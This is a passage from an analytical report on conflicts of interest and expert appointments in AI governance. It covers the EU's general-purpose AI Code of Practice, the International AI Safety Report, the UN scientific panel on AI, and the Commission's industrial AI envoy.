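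All three members of the consortium had ties to companies that the Code would regulate. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave the firm a "Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, after drafting had begun. Wavestone also worked with Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business. Accenture bought Intellera in April 2024. Accenture sells generative AI services and describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS. Corporate members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and in return get "input on CEPS research priorities".

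Earlier reports had said that Wavestone had no developers of general-purpose models among its clients. That may have been literally true, because a firm can help sell a company's product without having that company as a client. But a firm that helps sell Microsoft's products still has a reason to stay on good terms with Microsoft.

These firms had real interests in the Code, but it is less obvious what sort of Code they would have wanted. Wavestone advised companies on complying with the AI Act, so complicated rules would have brought it work, while its partners in the software business wanted simple ones. CEPS had the least commercial interest in what the Code said, but its payments from the companies concerned were the most direct.

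How much the consultants could influence the Code depends on their summaries of participants' feedback. Participants returned roughly 350 feedback forms on the first draft, and the thirteen chairs, who had other jobs, could not have studied every one closely. A consultant who left an awkward point out of a summary might have kept it from them. However, the chairs could consult the original forms, and they met participants in working groups. Showing that the consultants' ties affected the Code would require a summary that misrepresented what a participant wrote, and nobody has produced one.

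Wavestone refused to tell the campaigners which tasks it carried out, citing its customers' privacy, and its partners did not respond. In December 2025, an academic asked the Commission for documents on the consultants' tasks. Two months later, in its first substantive answer, the Commission asked the academic to narrow the list to fifteen documents.

### The complaint and the BlackRock precedent

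Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl sent the Commission follow-up questions about the consultants and received no answer, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). They therefore announced that they would file a complaint with the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 4 June 2025.

The campaigners based their case on the Commission's own conditions for the contract. Under the tender, which Kroet quotes in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, companies taking part "must not be subject to conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance". Bidders also had to say whether they had a conflict. The EU's Financial Regulation, which governs spending from the EU budget, requires the Commission to reject a contractor whose interests could prevent it from working impartially. The campaigners argued that this rule plainly covered a consultancy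 with a commercial stake in AI policy.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who had co-written a study of conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, was more cautious. He told the campaigners that the Commission has wide discretion in choosing consultants and that ties to an industry do not automatically amount to a conflict. He considered the arrangement "not illegal" but possibly a political problem. He thought the important questions were whether the consortium had declared its ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Neither question has been answered publicly.

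The complainants had a good precedent. In 2020 the Commission hired BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to study how banking rules could take account of environmental and social risks. BlackRock invests heavily in banks and in the industries that such rules would affect. Its bid of about €280,000 was also unusually low, and Anjinho's predecessor, Emily O'Reilly, thought it could look like an attempt to gain influence over rules that mattered to BlackRock's clients.

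O'Reilly concluded that officials should have checked more rigorously whether BlackRock had a conflict of interest. She did not find maladministration, the Ombudsman's term for a failure of good administration, mainly because the rules that the officials had to apply were too vague. She asked the Commission to clarify its procurement guidelines and to consider proposing a stronger Financial Regulation. According to the Ombudsman's guide, the Commission then told its staff to exclude bidders with professional conflicts of interest, and legislators changed the law to the same effect.

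The BlackRock precedent helps the complainants mainly because the Commission could no longer claim afterwards that its rules were unclear. But the AI case is weaker on the facts, because BlackRock was to write the study itself, whereas Wavestone and its partners supported the people who did the writing. An official could reasonably have decided that a software partnership would not distort the organising of meetings, though it would be harder to say that about summarising comments.

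No decision on the complaint appears to be public. Anjinho later described three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, none of them about the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One concerned the Code. An MEP had pointed out possible discrepancies between the Code and the Act, including on how developers report energy consumption, and Anjinho asked the Commission for more clarity, as the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports. The inquiry concerns whether the authors stayed faithful to the law, which would matter more to most readers than who arranged the meetings.

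### Separate rooms for the companies

More broadly, the campaigners charged that AI developers had captured the process. The developers took part in the same plenary and working group meetings as everyone else, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies, nearly half of those on the reported list, received invitations, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

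The other roughly 350 organisations had much less contact with the chairs. In the online meetings, they submitted questions in advance through a polling tool, and other participants voted on which ones the chairs should answer. They could respond with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council could not get a full list of individual participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

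Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, who denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This is difficult to reconcile with the Commission's documents. The 2024 call promised developers dedicated workshops, on the grounds that the Code was mainly addressed to them, and the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a fourth round of these workshops in March 2025. Civil society groups got their first workshop only after the third draft. According to a participant from the rights organisation Article 19, the chairs told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

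The Commission could have made a stronger case by justifying the difference instead of denying it. Signing the Code was voluntary, and the chairs could learn some things about the models only from their developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Google also complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true by number of participants.

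If the campaigners' sources are right, the AI Office broke a promise, which is more damaging. It had promised to write minutes of the developers' workshops and share them with all participants, but the sources said it never distributed them. The Commission later listed about five sets of minutes among documents it could release, so they did exist. Had the participants received them in time, they would have known what the companies were asking for and could have replied.

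The imbalance may have grown towards the end, when the chairs were finishing the Code in private. At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had been holding bilateral meetings with the Commission and had exclusive access to the latest text. They gave no details, but Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission until that year, so he may well have known.

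### Three edits, draft by draft

To see whether this access had changed the text, the campaigners compared the drafts of December 2024 and March 2025 with confidential papers that companies had sent to national governments. They found several places where the chairs had moved towards the companies' position.

| Issue | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
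|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, illegal discrimination | On the list of systemic risks that developers must assess | Among other risks "for potential consideration" | Off the list of specified risks, though developers must consider fundamental rights when identifying further risks |
| Training data obtained from others | Developers carry out copyright checks on the datasets | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No equivalent measure |
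| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibits infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards |

The change on discrimination is the best evidence of company influence. Google and Microsoft asked for it in identical wording, so they had probably coordinated, and the chairs then made it. This fits the accusation, but consultations exist so that authors can change their drafts, and the chairs may have made the change only because they found the request persuasive.

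The companies had a legal argument on this issue. The Act defines systemic risks as those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A simple program that screens job applicants can also discriminate, so one can argue that discrimination is not specific to frontier AI. Their opponents could cite the same definition, which also mentions negative effects on "fundamental rights". A chair with no outside interests could have sided with either.

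The wording of the law explains the copyright changes less well, and the companies had more at stake in them. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. Google and Microsoft argued that the proposed checks on other people's datasets would reverse the burden of proof by making developers show they had done nothing wrong. The chairs softened that measure, then dropped it. On infringing output, they changed their position more than once, and the final wording is firmer than the third draft, so the companies did not consistently get their way.

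Meanwhile the Commission's stance was changing. In February 2025, a month before the third draft and after criticism from Meta and Google, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". In April the US government's mission to the EU sent a letter opposing the Code. The chairs knew that the AI Office would judge their text and that the project would look like a failure if the big developers refused to sign. An anonymous participant from civil society described the aim as giving the companies "enough to get them to sign". Declaring their interests would not have protected the chairs from this pressure, which had nothing to do with their finances.

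### Catastrophes, everyday harms and a text that was "too strict"

Rights groups objected to the structure of the risk list as well as to individual edits. The second draft separated systemic risks, such as help with nuclear weapons or a loss of human oversight, from "additional risks for consideration". Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 complained that harms to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment were in the optional group. After the third draft, seven MEPs who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen, alarmed that assessing such risks had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Reporters Without Borders left the process.

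Four risks remained on the Code's specified list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This list would suit existential-risk advocates as well as companies. Bengio had warned for years about catastrophic risks, and Anderljung, Privitera, Rajkumar and Zacherl had all worked on the safety of advanced AI. Someone who believed that such people had captured the Code could cite the list as evidence.

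Intellectual commitments were probably not the main reason discrimination came off the mandatory list, because the same thirteen people had put it there in their second draft and removed it after companies objected. Their commitments may still have affected which risks they were most willing to fight for, since the companies also disliked much of the safety chapter and the chairs kept the four catastrophic risks in it. Both accusations could be partly right without any collusion.

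The companies thought the authors had gone too far in the other direction. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation in the EU. It announced in February 2025, five months before the chairs finished, that it would not sign. Google and Microsoft argued that the Code went beyond the Act. Technology businesses also pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act, but it declined at that point, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

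Complaints from both sides do not show that the Code was balanced, because companies have an incentive to call any rule too strict and campaigners to call any compromise too weak. The list of signatories is slightly better evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed in the summer of 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, as it had said it would. So the final text was acceptable to most of the companies it was meant to regulate, as one would expect of a voluntary code, but it was not so weak that all of them signed. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the Code was adequate.

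### A stricter rule for the scientific panel

The AI Act also set up a scientific panel, whose members advise the AI Office and can formally alert it when a model seems to pose a systemic risk. Under Article 68, members must have expertise, be independent, and be able to work carefully and objectively. These criteria resemble those for the Code's chairs, but the Act defines independence as independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and the AI Office must actively manage conflicts of interest.

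Each panel member must also write a declaration of interests, and the law requires its publication. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, two days after the AI Office opened its call for chairs. So when the office told applicants that it might publish their declarations, legislators had already decided that panel members' declarations must be public.

The panel's test is stricter about ties to companies that provide AI than about other interests. A university researcher whose spin-off sells an AI tool for reading X-rays could fail it, because the spin-off provides an AI system, even if the tool has nothing to do with frontier AI. A researcher whose salary comes from a foundation that campaigns for AI regulation would pass, as would someone with shares in a firm that tests models but makes none. The AI Office could still exclude either of them under its general duty to manage conflicts,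 but the Act does not require it to.

The Commission opened applications for up to 60 places in June 2025. Outsiders will find it difficult to judge how strictly it applied the test, because it does not normally explain rejections and the published declarations cover only people who passed. Readers can use the declarations to check whether a member with a questionable interest was accepted, but not whether the Commission rejected good candidates over trivial interests.

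The Commission began work that autumn on a code for labelling AI-generated content, and officials again recruited volunteers through an open call. They appointed Kalina Bontcheva, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, to chair the group on companies that build generative systems, and Anja Bechmann, a media scholar at Aarhus University, to chair the group on organisations that publish what those systems produce. Their vice-chairs were also academics. The change of subject mattered more than any change in the rules, because specialists in detecting fake images are easier to find outside AI companies than specialists in frontier models.

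### An envoy from Siemens

In May 2026, news emerged that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had chosen Jim Hagemann Snabe as the EU's first special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, the German engineering company. His unpaid post runs until the end of March 2027, and he is to write a report on AI infrastructure, advanced AI and the use of AI in industry. The Commission chose him by invitation and seems not to have applied any test comparable to the one it had set for the Code's chairs two years earlier.

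Bertuzzi (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*, reported that 41 centre-left MEPs had questioned the choice of Snabe as AI envoy. On 10 June, Transparency International EU, Corporate Europe Observatory, The Good Lobby and LobbyControl wrote to the Commission, pointing to three of Snabe's posts, which are listed in the press release *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). Snabe chairs Siemens and sits on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory added that Snabe owns "millions of euros worth of stock in AI companies", without giving a breakdown.

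Snabe's posts overlap unusually directly with his subjects. A recommendation that Europe should build more data centres could help Bloom Energy, and one that factories should adopt AI faster could help Siemens. Siemens had also been one of the main supporters of exempting products covered by EU machinery rules from parts of the AI Act, and legislators adopted the exemption in the summer of 2026, according to Világgazdaság's *Von der Leyen nevezte ki, most fél Brüsszel ellene fordult* (2026). Snabe's report cannot have led to the exemption, because he had only just been appointed. Siemens can also reach von der Leyen through European Tech Creators, a new lobby group it belongs to, which has met her and hopes to do so every quarter.

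The Commission answered that Snabe's report would be public and open to scrutiny by anyone. It also said that it had put safeguards in place, including some for any return to industry after he leaves the post, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put robust safeguards in place*. The campaigners were more worried that he would be chairing Siemens while writing the report. There is a reasonable case for choosing someone like Snabe, since officials who want factories to use AI can learn a lot from a person who has run large industrial companies, and his main interest was never hidden. The Commission weakened that case by refusing to give MEPs and Politico several documents about the appointment.

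When the Commission did not reply to the June letter, the campaigners went to the Ombudsman, Anjinho, who opened an inquiry on 10 September 2026. At that stage the inquiry concerned the Commission's failure to reply, although Transparency International described it as an inquiry into the appointment. Anjinho gave the Commission until 29 September to remedy that failure, as MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) reported.

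Anjinho later opened an inquiry into the appointment itself, to examine whether the Commission had properly identified, assessed and managed any actual or potential conflict of interest, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*, which relayed a Politico report. Her staff would study Commission documents and might interview officials. The case page, the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), is dated 12 November and refers to both the staff regulations and the Commission's rules on special advisers. The campaigners want the Commission to revoke the appointment, which Anjinho can recommend but not order.

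## 2023–2026: international panels and experts who sit on several of them

At least five of the thirteen people who drafted the EU's Code of Practice also worked on the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI that the British government has run since 2023. One of the five, Yoshua Bengio, chaired the report and in March 2026 also became co-chair of a new United Nations panel on AI. Governments and international bodies made these appointments separately and by different methods.

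### How Britain chose a chair

The British government announced Bengio's appointment as Chair on 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The countries at the summit had agreed to support a review of existing research on frontier AI that would make no policy recommendations, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Britain chose the Chair as host of the summit. It mentioned his Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, and his seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board.

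Officials already knew Bengio, who had joined the advisory board of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce two months earlier, according to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*. The board's vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also the prime minister's representative for the summit. That November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which then provided the secretariat for Bengio's report. Gavin Newsom made a similar choice in California a year later, when he appointed scholars who were already working with the state.

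Earlier in 2023 Bengio had also signed an open letter warning of the "risk of extinction from AI", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The government therefore asked someone already publicly committed to a view on AI's dangers to summarise the evidence on them. A sceptic of equal standing would have been hard to find outside the industry. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, thought fears of extinction were exaggerated, but he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Hinton had left Google that spring and was about as worried as Bengio.

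### Writers, advisers and national nominees

The UK government published its rules for the report in February 2024, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Under these rules, the Chair makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and wording, and appoints a group of senior advisers. Civil servants in the secretariat advise him on whom to recruit, collect comments on drafts and coordinate the edits. They have no formal control over the text, but they do some of the work that worried critics when the EU's consultants did it.

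Each country invited to the summit nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, as do the UN, the EU and the OECD. Members comment on drafts. If they cannot agree, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix. Governments therefore cannot block a sentence, though they can in the climate panel's summaries.

The UK government's July 2025 list of nominees to the *International AI Safety Report*'s panel has 33 places, two of them vacant. More than half of the 31 nominees worked for governments, public agencies or international organisations. The US nominee was a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. South Korea's nominee is listed with the same job title as Nigeria's, presumably because of a copying error. Such a panel can tell the Chair how governments will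 receive a draft, but many of its members could not have checked the science.

The interim *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, May 2024) had 75 contributors, including the national nominees. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update from that October, lists writers from Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and the KIRA Center in Berlin. These are universities and non-profits, so the writers were more independent of industry than the members of the 2018 American commission had been, though less independent of philanthropic funders.

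Bengio chose a broader range of senior advisers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both worry about humans losing control of AI. It also lists Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for modest forecasts of AI's effect on growth. This looks like an attempt at the kind of balance the US National Academies would recognise. It is hard to judge how much the sceptics changed the report, because Bengio decided on the wording and outsiders would need the earlier drafts to see what changed.

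The 2024 rules also say that reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". They do not explain what counts as an interest, who should check it, or whether a writer with a conflict has to step aside. The contributor lists give affiliations, and Bengio's in October 2025 included LawZero, a non-profit he had founded that June. Affiliations don't show whether a contributor has grants, fees or shares.

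The UK government had promised to review the rules before each further report. By October 2025, the only change it had logged on the page containing the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), was a new list of nominees.

### A contract that only Mila could win

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) paid for the writing through Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. A first contract, in August 2024, was worth £200,000. DSIT awarded it without competition because, according to its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), only Mila could do the work "owing to technical reasons".

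In April 2025 DSIT gave notice in *International Resource* (2025) of a second award to Mila, this time for £720,000 and again without competition. Mila was to find, employ and pay the specialists who would write the next report, along with designers, proofreaders and other staff. The listed costs do not include a fee for Bengio.

DSIT gave two reasons for choosing Mila. It wanted the writers to be accountable to the Chair, and thought this required his institute to hold their contracts. It also wanted a contractor that knew the field well enough to recruit experts, and praised Mila's large concentration of academic researchers.

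The argument about accountability has some merit, because if the AI Safety Institute had hired the writers itself, they would have been employed by the government that commissioned the report. But the argument is also circular, because a minister picked Bengio directly and officials then cited "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio" as the reason nobody else could have the money. The department overstated its case when it claimed that no other organisation could provide this link to the Chair. A university or science academy could have employed people Bengio selected, under a contract that put him in charge of their work. The praise for Mila's researchers is an even weaker justification, since most of the writers named that October worked elsewhere.

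The department called Bengio the "Director" of Mila in the notice. By November, his office was describing him as Mila's scientific adviser, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The difference matters when assessing the award because a director, unlike an adviser, is normally responsible for an institute's finances.

Officials did prepare a conflicts assessment for the Mila contract. The Procurement Act 2023 requires them to look for conflicts of interest before they award a contract like this one and to record what they find. The Act covers people who act for the department on a purchase and people who influence its decision, so whether it covers Bengio depends largely on whether he had any say in where the money went. Officials must also address circumstances that could lead a reasonable person to wrongly suspect a conflict. They do not have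 to publish any of this, and the only public trace of the Mila assessment is the word "Yes" beside the question of whether officials had prepared one.

Peter Kahl, who writes a newsletter on governance, reports in *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026) that a member of the House of Lords later asked the government to publish the assessment or at least a summary. A minister answered that the Act requires only confirmation that an assessment exists, and that the department had given that confirmation. He did not say whether a summary would follow. Kahl points out that the assessment is not missing just because it is confidential. But the public cannot tell whether officials considered Bengio's tie to Mila and judged it harmless, or looked only at the civil servants who handled the paperwork.

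### A grant for the adviser's own non-profit

The AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK government named Bengio to the project's advisory board in July 2025. The project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to the institute, as well as Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric Schmidt, who chaired the 2018 American commission.

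The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the fund. Staff shortlisted 101, outside reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded. One was LawZero's proposal for "Scientist AI", a system that would judge and explain without pursuing goals of its own.

A second question about this grant was asked in the Lords in October 2026. Kahl reports that the government valued the grant at up to £697,756 over 21 months, for staff costs and overheads. The money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. The government also said that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". It did not answer the part of the question about what interests the board's members had declared and whether any had recused themselves.

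The answer addresses the most obvious worry, that Bengio voted for his own grant. It does not address a smaller one, that advisers can influence a fund's priorities before anyone applies. The institute published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so members could have shaped the call only if officials had consulted them earlier. Roughly one application in thirteen succeeded, so early knowledge of the fund's priorities would have been useful. Kahl does not claim that Bengio had such knowledge, and calls these "questions for the institution, not allegations against the scientist".

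By February 2026, while Bengio was still chairing the report, the institute that ran his secretariat was funding his non-profit, LawZero. If the contract to pay the writers through Mila was meant to keep them at a distance from the government, the grant to LawZero reduced that distance for their Chair.

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced a much larger sum for LawZero, up to 300 million Canadian dollars. In a press release, LawZero (2026) described the funding as support for an alternative to AI systems that act autonomously. Bengio chairs the group that advises Canada's AI Safety Institute, and Germany is one of the UN panel's funders. Governments are more likely to pay for an alternative if they believe that ordinary frontier AI is dangerous, so LawZero has an interest in the conclusions of the reports Bengio leads.

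That interest may make it harder for Bengio to change his opinion, because if he came to think the danger was exaggerated, he would now be undermining the case for his own organisation and the jobs of its staff. It almost certainly did not create the opinion, which he held publicly two years before LawZero existed.

### Who checks how the roles fit together?

Kahl's main argument is that everyone making these decisions can follow their own rules correctly without anyone asking how an expert's roles affect one another. Procurement officials check a contract, grant reviewers check applications, and whoever makes an appointment checks whether the candidate is suitable. Kahl asks only that each body consider an expert's other posts where they bear on the job it is offering. He does not want a global supervisor of expert appointments, and he accepts that a British department cannot audit choices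 made by Canada or the UN.

British officials have done this in at least one case. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the old taskforce board, also chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he planned to take a job at Anthropic. They assessed the two roles together and in August agreed that he would withdraw from decisions that could benefit the company. McDonald (2026), the science minister, set this out in a letter to the MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Clifford's new job became public on 2 September, and four days later he decided to resign from ARIA. He agreed to stay until 6 November under tighter conditions, including fortnightly reports from ARIA to the department.

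Clifford's case was easier to spot because a company was hiring the head of a public funding body. Bengio's posts were advisory, mostly at universities and non-profits, and each seemed to follow naturally from the last. Nobody had to ask whether he could keep them all. The Clifford case shows that the check Kahl wants is workable, but also that the public may hear about the safeguards only once an MP asks.

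### Forty members from more than 2,600 candidates

The UN General Assembly decided in 2025 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which will report every year on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. More than 2,600 people were candidates for its 40 seats. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Secretary-General António Guterres then put forward a list, and the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers.

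Candidates also had to declare their interests. Kahl reports that the UN assessed the declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. This procedure was more careful than the one the EU used for its chairs or the one Newsom used for his co-leads, and Kahl cites it as an example of how to do it well. But the UN has not published the declarations.

The UN's official list, *Panel Members*, includes several people from business. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is the chief scientist of Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, the largest Russian bank, and Román Orús co-founded a Spanish company, Multiverse Computing. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic, but Microsoft is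 a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Google is a large shareholder in Anthropic.

The UN aimed for a geographically diverse panel and achieved this by nationality, but the members' employers are less evenly spread. The four members from American technology companies are listed under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. Only two members are listed under the United States, but at least eleven of the forty hold posts at American universities or companies. Sorting the list by employer would therefore show more about the panel's independence from industry, or from one country's research culture, than sorting it by nationality.

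### Objections at the vote

Most General Assembly appointments pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one on the panel's members because it objected to the panel's existence, calling it "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

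Ukraine was the only one of these countries reported to have raised a conflict of interest. It supported the panel but was concerned about an expert Russia had nominated. It presumably meant Neznamov, the only Russian member, who also chairs his country's national commission on AI ethics. Sberbank is majority-owned by the Russian state, so his tie to industry is also a tie to a government. Serving in a personal capacity does little to make a member in that position independent, because he still has to go back to his job.

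Britain told the Assembly that the panel's legitimacy would depend on trust in its independence and on its ability to reflect diverse perspectives. China wanted the panel to concentrate on helping countries build their own AI capacity, and Iran wanted more attention to developing countries. The Chinese and Iranian positions concern what the panel should study, which states may care about more than who sits on it.

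### Criticism in 2026

The first detailed criticism concerned the panel's rules. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June, that states had adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on anything more specific. The resolution did not set out how the panel should draw up its own procedures. In the climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member states decides the procedures, including the conflict-of-interest policy.

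Oweke attributes the omission to a dispute over independence. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel and more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but Oweke doubts that it can be, because four members have their main jobs at such firms. He had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, and his side had lost some ground in this dispute, but his point about the missing procedures holds whichever side was right.

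Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, went further in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published in Tech Policy Press in July after the panel's preliminary report came out. The panel had named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but had not disclosed how much each gave, in money or in kind, or on what conditions. It had also not published any declarations of members' interests. The researchers wrote that this was "not evidence of capture", but that readers had to take the panel's independence on trust.

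Tucker and colleagues also questioned the panel's choice of subjects. The preliminary report gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk much more space than the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems. They thought this matched the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members, whose integrity they did not doubt. The panel had not explained how it chose or ranked topics.

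The British government asked for a narrow review of frontier AI, which explains the British report's emphasis on the subject without reference to its Chair's opinions. The UN panel had a much wider mandate, and its members include a physicist who measures space radiation, an expert on children's rights and a scientist who models coastlines. Neither the mandate nor the membership as a whole explains its emphasis on frontier AI. The members may have decided together that frontier AI was the most urgent subject, which would be defensible, or a few well-known members may have had more influence than the other thirty-odd. The panel could settle this by publishing its reasons and a record of who proposed what.

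The panel warned that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but it then relied heavily on test scores and forecasts from developers and people close to them. Gladstone AI had the same problem with its evidence.

The critics disclosed ties of their own. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the funders its contributors were questioning.

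Oweke writes that states did not want the UN's digital office to serve as the panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. Tucker and colleagues found that the secretariat sat within the digital office anyway. That office had helped review the candidates, and its head, Amandeep Gill, is also the UN's nominee on the British report's advisory panel.

The most serious allegation came in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing, OpenAI and Anthropic. Byline Times is a British investigative news outlet. The headline quotes only one word from the UN, "Conflicts", which is not enough to show what the UN conceded. The UN may have accepted that some members had actual conflicts it had missed, or confirmed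 that some had declared interests, which it had then managed by recusal or other measures. An organisation that collects declarations from forty experts should expect to find a few conflicts, and would be less credible if it claimed to have found none.

Open Philanthropy has links to both companies and is a large funder of research on catastrophic risk, so ties of the kind Ahmed alleges would not be surprising. A panel with any specialists in that subject will probably include someone who shares a funder with one of the labs. Whether this biases the panel depends on how much money each member received, how recently, and whether it paid for work that the panel then assessed, all of which itemised declarations would show.

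### The names that recur

The table, based on the official lists, shows people who had a role in at least two of the four main bodies. It may be incomplete, since the British report alone has had well over a hundred contributors.

| Person | California report | EU Code of Practice | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Reviewed the draft | Chair, risk mitigation | Chair | Co-chair |
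| Rishi Bommasani | Lead writer | Vice-chair, transparency and copyright | Writer, interim report | – |
| Anka Reuel | Writer | Vice-chair, internal governance | – | – |
| Nuria Oliver | – | Chair, transparency and copyright | Spain's nominee | – |
| Daniel Privitera | – | Vice-chair, risk mitigation | Lead writer, later adviser to the Chair | – |
| Marietje Schaake | – | Chair, internal governance | Senior adviser, 2026 | – |
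| Balaraman Ravindran | – | – | India's nominee | Member |
| Teresa Ludermir | – | – | Senior adviser, 2026 | Member |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | – | – | Senior adviser, 2026 | Member |

Bengio is the only person in every column, though in California he only commented on a draft. He also sits on the scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office, under rules that require his declaration to be published. Most of the other links are between the British report and one other body. The overlap is proportionally largest in the EU, at five of thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, compared with at least four of forty members at the UN. The difference probably reflects how people were selected. The EU had a few weeks and a small pool of applicants willing to do months of unpaid work, while the UN had thousands of candidates and wanted people from every region.

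Some of the same people also worked on documents that governments only helped to produce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) had a steering committee of fourteen. Four of its members (Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) had also worked on that year's International AI Safety Report, as had two of the lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann. Staff from Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran much of the secretariat. This steering committee did include a representative of the developers, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. It also included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

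### For and against appointing the same people

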